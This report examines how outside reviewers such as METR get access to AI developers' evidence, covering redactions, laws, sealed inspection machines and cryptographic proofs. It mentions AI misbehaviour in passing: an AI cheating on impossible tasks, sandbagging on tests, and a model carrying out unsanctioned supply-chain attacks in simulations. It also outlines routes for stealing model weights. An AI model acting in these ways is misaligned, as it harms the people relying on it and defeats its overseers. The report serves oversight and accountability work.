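### Four criteria for a redaction

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on what it planned to hide. METR judged the redactions by four criteria, which it has used again since:

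- *Scope*: what kind of information has the developer removed, and how much?
- *Justification*: are the reasons it gives in public the right ones?
- *Balance*: do the redactions weigh the developer's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency?
- *Materiality*: does any hidden passage matter to a point on which METR and the developer disagree?

The last criterion is especially useful to readers because it shows whether they are missing something important or only a detail. In 2025 METR thought all the redactions were reasonable, but it found that two of the hidden items mattered to its conclusions: the estimated increase in computing used to train Opus 4, and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It recommended that Anthropic at least describe them. The final report outlined them, so readers knew what kind of evidence METR had relied on, even though they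 could not see the figures.

Courts ask similar questions when someone contests a confidential marking, but there the holder must persuade a judge. METR could only recommend a change.

### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, labeling four "intellectual property protection" and the fifth "public safety reasons". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* accepted the first label for three passages but said that the fourth was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. METR would have labeled the fifth "public safety and operational security reasons", since it also concerned how Anthropic protects itself.

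METR concluded that publishing any of the five hidden passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. The one exception METR found was that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. The hidden passages did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

This verdict is reassuring, but it covers only those five passages. Anthropic had also told METR many things in private messages, some of which changed the review. That information was never in the report, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published it.

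### Objections that readers cannot follow

METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. Private correspondence led it to lower one and drop three others:

| METR's objection | What Anthropic told METR privately | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The report said too little about whether training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power | Results of automated scans of the tasks, and of human checks | Lowered from significant to minor |
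| Anthropic had not explained why the model refused fewer safety-research tasks than earlier models had | Some information about the cause | Dropped (had been minor) |
| Anthropic had not checked whether the model mentioned its own cheating when it reasoned about impossible tasks | It generally did | Dropped (had been minor) |
| The report withheld the score from a test whose result Anthropic did not trust | The score was low | Dropped (had been minor) |

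Anthropic added information on the last point to a later draft. For the other three, readers have to trust METR's judgment of answers they cannot see. For example, METR learned that the automated scan had failed on 4% of the training tasks. Anthropic had people check those tasks, which did not seem more worrying than the rest. An opposing expert might have asked how many of the tasks these people read and what they were looking for.

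Anthropic's private answers did not always help it. The company told METR that one experiment had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that score, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in other experiments. What Anthropic said about the model's training also made METR less willing to assume that Opus 4.6 would behave like its predecessor. METR reworded that objection before publication to reveal less about the training. The rewording was the only redaction to its review.

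Anthropic revised its report after seeing the first draft of METR's review, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor objections. METR published its reviews of both versions of the report and recommends the earlier review, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. The public can therefore see which faults Anthropic fixed after METR noticed them. In a lawsuit, early drafts written by the party holding the evidence would often stay secret.

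Anthropic could veto publication of the review, but METR could say publicly throughout that it was doing one, which made the veto less dangerous. If the review had never appeared, people would have asked why. METR still wanted Anthropic to be able to remove only secrets from future reviews.

### A missing answer in a staff survey

A review from May 2026 shows what access to the underlying evidence can add. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 could not take over research and development. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, and reported that none thought it could.

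Five of the respondents had at first answered differently, as Anthropic had disclosed elsewhere. Anthropic had then contacted them and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question again. METR therefore objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic was expected to correct this.

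A bigger problem was that the questionnaire's lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out. If all 15 remaining employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could have reported the same result. One heading in the survey also referred to abilities "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards "Unlikely".

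METR found the report's evidence inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a field of research, and because METR had run its own tests of the model. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had invited METR and could have vetoed its review, yet METR rejected the company's argument in public. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review.

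### Four companies and a silent exit

In February and March 2026, METR tried a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents that the companies were using internally, including unreleased models. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR argues that reviewing a company periodically is much more promising than reviewing one model when it goes on sale, because a model can be dangerous before then.

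According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought rather than the summaries users often get. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

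The companies received a draft of that public report a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. But the companies had no right to approve the report, which gave METR more independence than it had in its reviews for Anthropic. Two other terms, though, favored the companies.

A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. If five companies had joined and one had left after reading an alarming private report, the public would have seen a report on four companies and assumed that only four had taken part. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the terms would have hidden it. The terms may have been necessary to get four competitors to join a first attempt.

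Companies could remove or anonymize any non-public fact about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting details that supported its main claims were left out without a note.

METR said it accepted this because its work depends on good relations with the companies, which affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions but describes the exercise as a pilot that was not designed to provide robust accountability.

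An editor might cut a weak and marginal claim about anyone, but METR had a reason to be gentler in borderline cases, and readers cannot tell how many there were. Comparisons between companies could also have been useful, for instance to a regulator deciding which to inspect first.

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. By early December, no second report on all four companies seems to have appeared, but METR had done a much deeper assessment of one of them.

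### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Anthropic wants outsiders to read that material and report their conclusions. It is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and another nonprofit, SecureBio.

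METR's team had started studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research in August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

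That conclusion is public, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Under the new terms, METR could say that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether the findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

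Anthropic's private evidence differed from its public account in at least one important way. Its public report in August described the speed-up that AI gave its research as significant but still smaller than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was not false, but it made the company sound further from the threshold than its own figures did.

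METR also disagreed with Anthropic about what to conclude. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself.

METR did some of its work in this period without the new terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could still veto what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers expect different terms in future.

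### Parliament asks for the missing pages

On November 27, a committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's assessment. The company refused a week later. White (2026) wrote on its behalf, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the missing information was too commercially sensitive to provide. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

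The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He argued that a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify keeping it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Courts accept much the same argument when they issue protective orders. But a committee of politicians has many members and staff, and Anthropic might reasonably want to know who would read the document and how they would store it.

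*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on METR's assessment, backed a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. A legislature with subpoena power does not need a developer's permission to obtain evidence, but it would still need experts to interpret it.

### What laws and policies require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to giving critics access. Companies sign it voluntarily and can then use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. For the most capable models, signatories promise testing by qualified independent evaluators. A company is excused if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for suitable evaluators and can't find any.

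After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chains of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish criteria for choosing among applicants, and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. A critic can therefore apply, and point to the criteria if the developer refuses. But the developer still chooses the evaluators, and the required access covers only the model, not the developer's logs or internal documents.

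The AI Act lets the European Commission compel a developer to give access to a model, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Only the regulator has this power. A company that builds products on someone else's model may file a complaint, and an ordinary critic can only try to persuade officials to act.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to hire any. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and they must keep the unredacted information for five years. Those records could help a later challenger, because a court can order a company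 to produce only what it still has. The state attorney general enforces the law, which gives outside critics no right to see the originals.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach. It also creates a state office to oversee large developers but does not give their opponents access either.

Developers have made looser promises of their own. Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, may request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and thought it should next time. Government institutes also test some models for weapons risks, usually by agreement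 with the developer.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to go further. His November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside labs, along with government power to block risky training. Evaluators working inside a lab could notice problems that are left out of reports, and a legal duty would stop a company from removing them when relations worsened. But if developers appointed the evaluators, the law would mainly make today's arrangements permanent.

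None of these laws, policies or proposals gives a right of access to a challenger the developer did not choose. Regulators can sometimes get access without the developer's consent, but a researcher, customer or campaign group still needs that consent or a lawsuit.

### How a reviewer differs from an opposing expert

| | METR at an AI developer | Opposing expert under a court's protective order |
|---|---|---|
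| Who chooses the person? | The developer decides whom to admit | The challenger, though the holder may object |
| Who pays? | METR's donors, while developers supply free use of their models | The challenger |
| Who can compel an answer? | Nobody | The judge |
| Who can suppress a criticism? | The developer can remove secrets, and under some agreements could veto the whole review | The holder cannot stop the expert from telling the court, but the public may not hear it |
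| Who must respond? | Nobody | The judge or jury, if the case gets that far |

METR's funding is more independent than that of the experts on either side of a lawsuit. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses large amounts of free model access. Its money comes mainly from foundations and other donors, and METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments over six months. METR still has an incentive to please developers, since a developer could hurt it by inviting a different reviewer next time. That incentive is subtler than the financial motive the Gujarat auditors who passed polluting factories had to please their clients.

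METR can also dissent in public more freely than many opposing experts can. Toyota's critics could refer to one task only by the code name "Task X", and Halderman waited almost two years for his report on Georgia's voting machines to be released. METR said publicly within weeks that Anthropic's survey was weak. But a judge could release Halderman's report over the holder's objections, while METR cannot appeal a redaction to anyone.

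### Is cooperation worth the price?

Supporters of cooperative review can point out that it reaches evidence no lawsuit would. A court won't order discovery unless the challenger has a legal claim, and it is hard to see who could have sued over an unreleased model that four companies were using only internally. Cooperation also makes staff more candid. Anthropic volunteered that a scan had failed and an experiment had gone wrong. During a lawsuit, a company's lawyers would probably not have allowed this unless someone asked exactly the right question. The developer can also fix a fault while it still matters, before it has to defend a case.

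It may also be safer. METR kept the first report within a small team before Anthropic let it share the material with the rest of METR's core staff, and a developer can stop cooperating with a reviewer that leaks. But METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Critics can reply that a developer with something serious to hide could decline to take part, choose a less demanding reviewer, answer narrowly or leave before publication. METR's good experience with Anthropic is therefore weak evidence of how the method would work on an unwilling company. Study 329 shows how long a company can defend a bad summary.

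Another objection holds even if everyone is honest. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young to rely on auditors verifying companies' claims. Researchers have not settled how to measure the danger, so they need to see and debate the evidence to develop good standards, and they cannot base them on a reviewer's private judgment. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

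The November assessment supports this argument. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to weigh it. A second expert who starts from different suspicions is most likely to notice something new when the evidence is this ambiguous. At present, that expert would need Anthropic's permission to see it.

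## Could challengers inspect model weights without taking them away?

If a judge or a new law let a challenger's expert examine a model without the developer's permission, the expert would have to run the model, train it further or measure what happens inside it while it works. Michael Barr could find faults in Toyota's software by reading it, because engineers had written it in a language that other engineers understand. But an automated training process produces a model's weights, which are a list of perhaps a trillion numbers that mean nothing to a reader. The weights must be on a powerful computer for the expert's tests, but that computer can stay with the developer.

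### Five levels of access

| Access | What the expert can do | Example of a claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Send prompts and read the answers | The product refuses dangerous requests |
| Queries with safeguards removed | Do the same with filters off, or with a version that does not refuse | The model lacks a dangerous ability, so it would be safe even if the filters failed |
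| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | A little extra training would not bring out a hidden ability |
| Internal activity | Record and change the signals inside the model as it works | The model did not score low on a test on purpose |
| Full copy | Do all of this anywhere, unsupervised | The same claims, without the developer watching |

Early outside tests of leading models relied mostly on queries. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries were not enough. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so testers may miss rare failures. A developer who knows the test questions can also fix the answers without fixing the underlying fault. In 2021, Google had told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as studying its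 inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

They also described an arrangement in which an expert may run any procedure on a model but may not copy its weights. In their comparison of test methods, this arrangement allowed every test of the model that full access did. A challenger therefore can't justify taking a copy by arguing that it would allow more tests. The better argument is independence, because a developer that hosts the tests can watch, delay or interrupt them, as the publishers say OpenAI did in its training-data sandbox.

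Developers can fairly reply that many disputes don't need deep access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that queries show how a system would behave in practice, while each stronger form of access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild it. If a developer claims that its chatbot won't give children advice on extreme diets, ordinary queries are probably the best test. If it claims that the model could not help an attacker even with its filters off, the expert needs a version without them. A judge could therefore grant the lowest level of access that can test the disputed claim, much as the NRC asks what a reader needs to know.

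In their January 2026 proposal for AI audits, Brundage and colleagues said that auditors with more access could be more confident in their conclusions. In an audit lasting a few weeks, auditors who could query several versions of a model, including versions without filters, could find obvious dangers but not deliberate concealment. With some internal access over several months, they could also catch a developer that had reported only its most favorable test results. To detect most concealment, they would need full access to every model for years. Brundage and colleagues estimated costs from $300,000 for the shortest audit to several million dollars a year for the deepest. These figures are very uncertain. They are mostly for audits that cover more than a single disputed claim, so one expert's inspection should cost less, but a small campaign group would still struggle to pay for it.

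### A terabyte and a page of notes

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or a million megabytes. A hundred pages of notes at 3,000 characters a page come to about 300 kilobytes. The time it would take to remove the weights depends almost entirely on the route:

| Route | Capacity | Time to remove one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten notes | 100 pages per daily visit | About 3.3 million visits, or 9,000 years |
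| Results that a reviewer has approved | 10 megabytes a day | About 270 years |
| Network connection | 1 megabyte a second | About 11.6 days |
| Portable drive | 1 terabyte or more | One visit |

Limits on note-taking, which lawyers often negotiate for source-code rooms, therefore do almost nothing to protect weights. The developer should instead remove drives and ports and cap how much data can leave the machine. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that a thief could shorten the transfer by compressing the weights, but still describes strict upload limits as one of the simplest and most effective defenses. Even if compression made the weights ten times smaller, copying them out at 10 megabytes a day would take 27 years.

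A thief might also try to hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model would normally have produced those answers. This could slow a theft from two days to more than a year. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) improves on this kind of check but acknowledges that its method cannot stop small secrets from leaving.

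A developer might have spent years and a great deal of money finding a training method that fits on one page. An expert who saw that page could memorize it, so no output limit would protect it. The simplest protection is to withhold the training method from an expert who has come to test the model, unless the dispute is about training.

Some design secrets are harder to separate from the weights. An expert who measures a model's internal activity will learn how many layers it has and how they are connected, which developers of closed models usually keep secret. To protect these secrets, the developer has to rely on vetting experts and restricting their later work, like the two-year bar on patent work in the Californian court's model order. A judge could bar the expert for two years from helping to design a rival's models. As with source code, strict terms could leave very few candidates,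 because many people who know how to measure internal activity probably work for AI developers or hope to.

### A supervised machine at the developer's site

The simplest technical aid is a computer that the expert can use but not take away. Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored laptops or work at the developer's offices. They compare this with the "clean rooms" that companies use before a merger, where selected people examine a competitor's secrets but take no part in related business decisions. For a disputed model, the procedure could go as follows:

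1. The developer copies the weights to a server with no internet connection. It gives the judge a *hash* of them, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single number.
2. The expert brings test prompts and software on a drive, which a technician checks for harmful code.
3. The expert runs the model, trains altered versions of it and records its internal activity. The altered versions and full recordings stay on the server.
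4. A reviewer who works for neither side checks the results that the expert wants to take away and enforces the size limit.
5. The server keeps a sealed backup of the expert's work until the dispute ends, so that nobody can erase it by accident.

The equipment is expensive but not unusual. One of Nvidia's B200 chips, which AI companies use to run large models, has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory. Six would hold a terabyte of weights, and a standard server has eight. Fine-tuning the whole model would take several times as much memory, although lighter methods train only a small addition to the model.

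This arrangement protects the weights much better than it protects the expert's tests. If the developer's staff can see the prompts, they learn what the challenger suspects and can prepare an answer or train the next model to pass the tests. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that stop the developer from observing or influencing the tests. In an ordinary supervised room, the expert has to trust the developer not to record the tests on its own server.

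### Sealing the machine

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that outside testing has to protect both sides' secrets. *Confidential computing* is one way to do this. A specially built processor encrypts everything in its working memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The protected area is called an *enclave*. Through *attestation*, the processor signs a certificate that identifies the software running inside, which outsiders can check before sending anything secret.

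Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can use an enclave together:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares test prompts and the code that scores the answers.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave. That side can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
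3. As the software loads, the machine computes a hash of each layer. The processor signs these hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. Each side compares the hashes with those of the published source code. Anyone can rebuild the software from that source and should get exactly the same hashes.
5. If everything matches, both sides send their secrets to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave runs code only after both have approved it.
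6. The enclave releases the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys the temporary key that protected its memory.

Each side may need to hide parts of its code from the other. The software allows this if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that it had tested this method on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, using a single Nvidia H100 chip. One evaluator used unpublished safety prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about harmful content. The evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The test went considerably further than a 2024 trial by Anthropic and Britain's AI safety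 institute. That trial involved only GPT-2, an old public model, and public test data, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software both trials used. NIST, the US standards agency, is now working with OpenMined on similar evaluations.

The pilot's evaluators cooperated with Google and received overall scores, but an opposing expert would want to read individual answers and follow up on the strange ones. The pilot's rule that both sides must approve all code would also let a hostile developer block any test. A judge could prevent this by approving whole categories of tests in advance and ruling quickly on the rest.

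Encryption slows the machine down only slightly:

- Trask and colleagues give a figure of less than 5% for the kind of machine used in the pilot.
- *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a loss of 4% to 8% on H100 chips, which shrank as the workload grew.
- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured 1% to 3% on B200 chips with a good configuration, and 30% to 40% with a poor one. Training, which matters for fine-tuning tests, lost 10% to 13%.

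Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in reporting small slowdowns. But they ran each workload on the same machine with and without the protection, and their tests included a model with 229 billion parameters spread over eight chips. They measured only speed, not whether the protection worked.

Trask and colleagues explain that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break this protection, and that both sides must also trust the manufacturer's unpublished low-level software. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators' secrecy depended mainly on the chip makers' hardware and on those companies not helping Google. A challenger could reasonably insist on a cloud company with no stake in the dispute.

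People with physical access to such machines have also broken their hardware protections. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes running safety tests in enclaves, cites one published attack and acknowledges that the method still depends on trusted hardware makers. A developer should therefore not put valuable weights in a challenger's office and rely on encryption alone. A guarded data center that belongs to neither side would better protect both the weights and the test prompts.

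Attestation also identifies the software without proving that it is safe. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a researcher who recently planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. A service that routes prompts then cut off three providers, apparently including one that runs models only in protected hardware. Miller does not establish how the secrets got out, and the hardware may have worked as designed. For a valuable model, it would be sensible to combine an enclave with locked doors, output limits and vetted people.

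### Proving which model gave an answer

Cryptographic proofs let a challenger check a test result without trusting the developer or a chip maker. The developer first publishes a *commitment*, a fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. The challenger sends a prompt, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that a model with those exact weights produced it. The challenger checks the proof on an ordinary computer. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

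Until recently this was far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older method at 388 seconds for a single run of a model with 7 billion parameters. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick, a public model with 400 billion parameters, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

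In November 2026 Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles the same model at about 110 tokens a second on one H100. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and then covers about 16 million requests. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds. Two other systems appeared in the same month:

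| System | Model tested | Measured cost | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 72 to 94 times the normal computing time | By default, checks only one output token per proof |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or 41 to 50 times the normal time | Not zero-knowledge |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds for one proof | By default, tolerates errors in just under half of the computation |

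This much computation would be impractical for every conversation with a popular chatbot but is manageable for an audit. At FlashProve's speed, one chip could process 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each in about two hours and 35 minutes. However, FlashProve's default setting would confirm only the next token after each request. According to Solberg (2026), whose paper *Sable* introduces a rival system of the same name, an optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including where it ends. But each proof reveals some information about the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

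FlashProve and Sable also apply their proofs to a slightly different model from the one customers use. Chips normally run models with rounded decimals, and tiny differences in rounding can change an answer, so both systems substitute a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version chose a different next token from the standard model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Sable's version did so at about 14% of positions in its own test. Some of these differences will be harmless changes of wording, but an expert would have to check that the substitute is as likely as the original to give dangerous answers.

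*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this problem by checking random samples of the computation that the real service performed. A developer that secretly used a cheaper model throughout would almost certainly fail the check. But the default tolerance is 50%, so a developer could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Cutting the tolerance to 10% would make each proof about 6.6 times as expensive. That would be worth the expense in a safety dispute, because altering one sentence can turn a dangerous answer into a refusal.

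Proofs are most useful when the challenger already has a good test and doubts that the developer ran it honestly. They do not hide the prompts from the developer, and they cannot show whether the test was well designed. An expert who wants to explore the model's internal activity still needs the supervised machine or the enclave.

### Copying a model through its answers

The inspection is meant to show the expert what the model can do, so the expert will learn this however well the developer protects the weights. Someone could also use the model's answers to train a competing model with similar abilities, which is called *distillation*. Constantin notes that AI labs have accused rivals of distillation campaigns this year.

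Output limits designed for weights may not prevent this. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would be about 4 gigabytes, or 0.4% of a terabyte. In the copyright case, the publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts to test OpenAI's models. Nothing suggests that anyone misused the answers, but a collection that large could be valuable to a competitor.

If the disputed model is already on sale, an inspection adds little to this risk, because a rival can already buy access and collect answers. The danger is greater if the model is unreleased, or if the expert can read the raw reasoning that ordinary users don't see. In those cases, the developer could keep all the answers on the inspection machine and let only scores and selected examples leave. Two hundred full answers, less than a megabyte in total, would give a judge plenty to read but would be of little use for training a competing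 model. The machine could also log every prompt, so the reviewer would notice if the expert asked thousands of questions unrelated to the dispute.

### Is it the model that people use?

An inspection is worthless if the developer supplies a safer model than the one its customers use. A developer that lied about this under a court order would risk severe penalties, but it could also supply the wrong version by mistake, because developers keep many versions of a model and change them often.

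To show that the inspected model is one customers use, the developer could publish commitments to the weights of every version in use before the inspection, and the expert could confirm that the machine held weights matching one of them. The expert or a reviewer would then send prompts through ordinary customer accounts and demand proofs that the same weights had produced the answers. They would need to choose these prompts at random and reveal the choice only after the developer had answered, so that the developer could not treat the tested conversations differently. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting about AI verification, describes proving which version is running as technically feasible with current methods.

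Other methods work from stored records. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that the developer commit to records of its computation and that a checker examine a random sample of them in an isolated room. The checker can run the recorded prompts again and compare the outputs. But if the checker accepts approximate matches, a cheating developer can hide changes within the tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) therefore argues for exact matches, which are possible if the checker reproduces the original conditions closely enough.

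Attestation could also identify the deployed model, but only on suitable hardware. Song notes that it does not cover Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. A developer that serves customers on those chips could move a copy to an Nvidia machine for inspection, but the certificate would then describe only the copy.

Systems with identical weights can still behave differently. Brundage and colleagues list many other settings that can change what a system does, including hidden instructions, filters, connected tools and rules that send some requests to another model. Suppose an expert finds in March that a chatbot reliably refuses to explain how to pick a particular lock. In April the developer loosens a filter, and the chatbot starts answering. The weights would still match, but the March result would no longer describe the product. The commitment should therefore cover these settings too,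 and the developer should have to report any change to them while the dispute lasts.

In a dispute about a past incident, the expert needs the model version that was running that day. The developer may since have replaced it and deleted the old settings. Challengers should ask the judge at the start to order the developer to preserve the weights and settings along with the logs. At a terabyte per version, a developer could keep dozens on a few shelves of ordinary drives.

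## Could challengers check weapons-relevant results?

A developer can keep a terabyte of weights on a locked machine while an expert tests them, but the dangerous part of a weapons test may be a single sentence, which the expert can remember. Suppose a developer asks its model how to get past the step at which amateurs usually fail to grow a certain pathogen, and the model answers correctly in 20 words. An expert who reads the answer can repeat it years later without having copied anything, and punishing the expert would not undo the harm.

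Holders have a much better argument for keeping weapons-relevant test results secret than for withholding price lists or chat logs. But the public also has the most to lose if a developer's claim about such a test is wrong.

### What developers publish and withhold

Developers usually describe these tests in a *system card*, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, or in a separate risk report. *SecureBio*, an online summary of Anthropic's work with the biosecurity organization of that name, lists several of the tests behind the system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview:

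- long tasks in which the model has to plan how to acquire a dangerous pathogen from start to finish
- multiple-choice questions on virology, some of which use images
- a task in which the model tries to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus but get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order.

Readers of such a list learn which abilities the developer tested and who helped, but they don't see the questions, the model's answers or the answer key. Developers have good reason to withhold these, since a correct answer could help an attacker and later models might memorize published questions. They have much less reason to withhold how many people or attempts a test involved, or what counted as a pass. Even a score alone carries some risk, because an attacker can use it to choose a model, but a developer that calls its model safe has usually revealed roughly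 what the score was.

### How governments test models

Government testers can see more than the public can. The main ones for general-purpose models are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary, and the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. A developer could therefore presumably stop cooperating, as it could with METR.

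These testers sometimes publish unwelcome results. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, tampering with software that others rely on. But a challenger has no right to question the institute's staff or see their evidence. Three days after that report, the institute described recent security improvements to its tests and the work that remained, so a developer may also reasonably ask how safe its secrets are with a government tester.

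Tests of whether people could use AI models to develop nuclear weapons are even more secret. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, runs these tests. It began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

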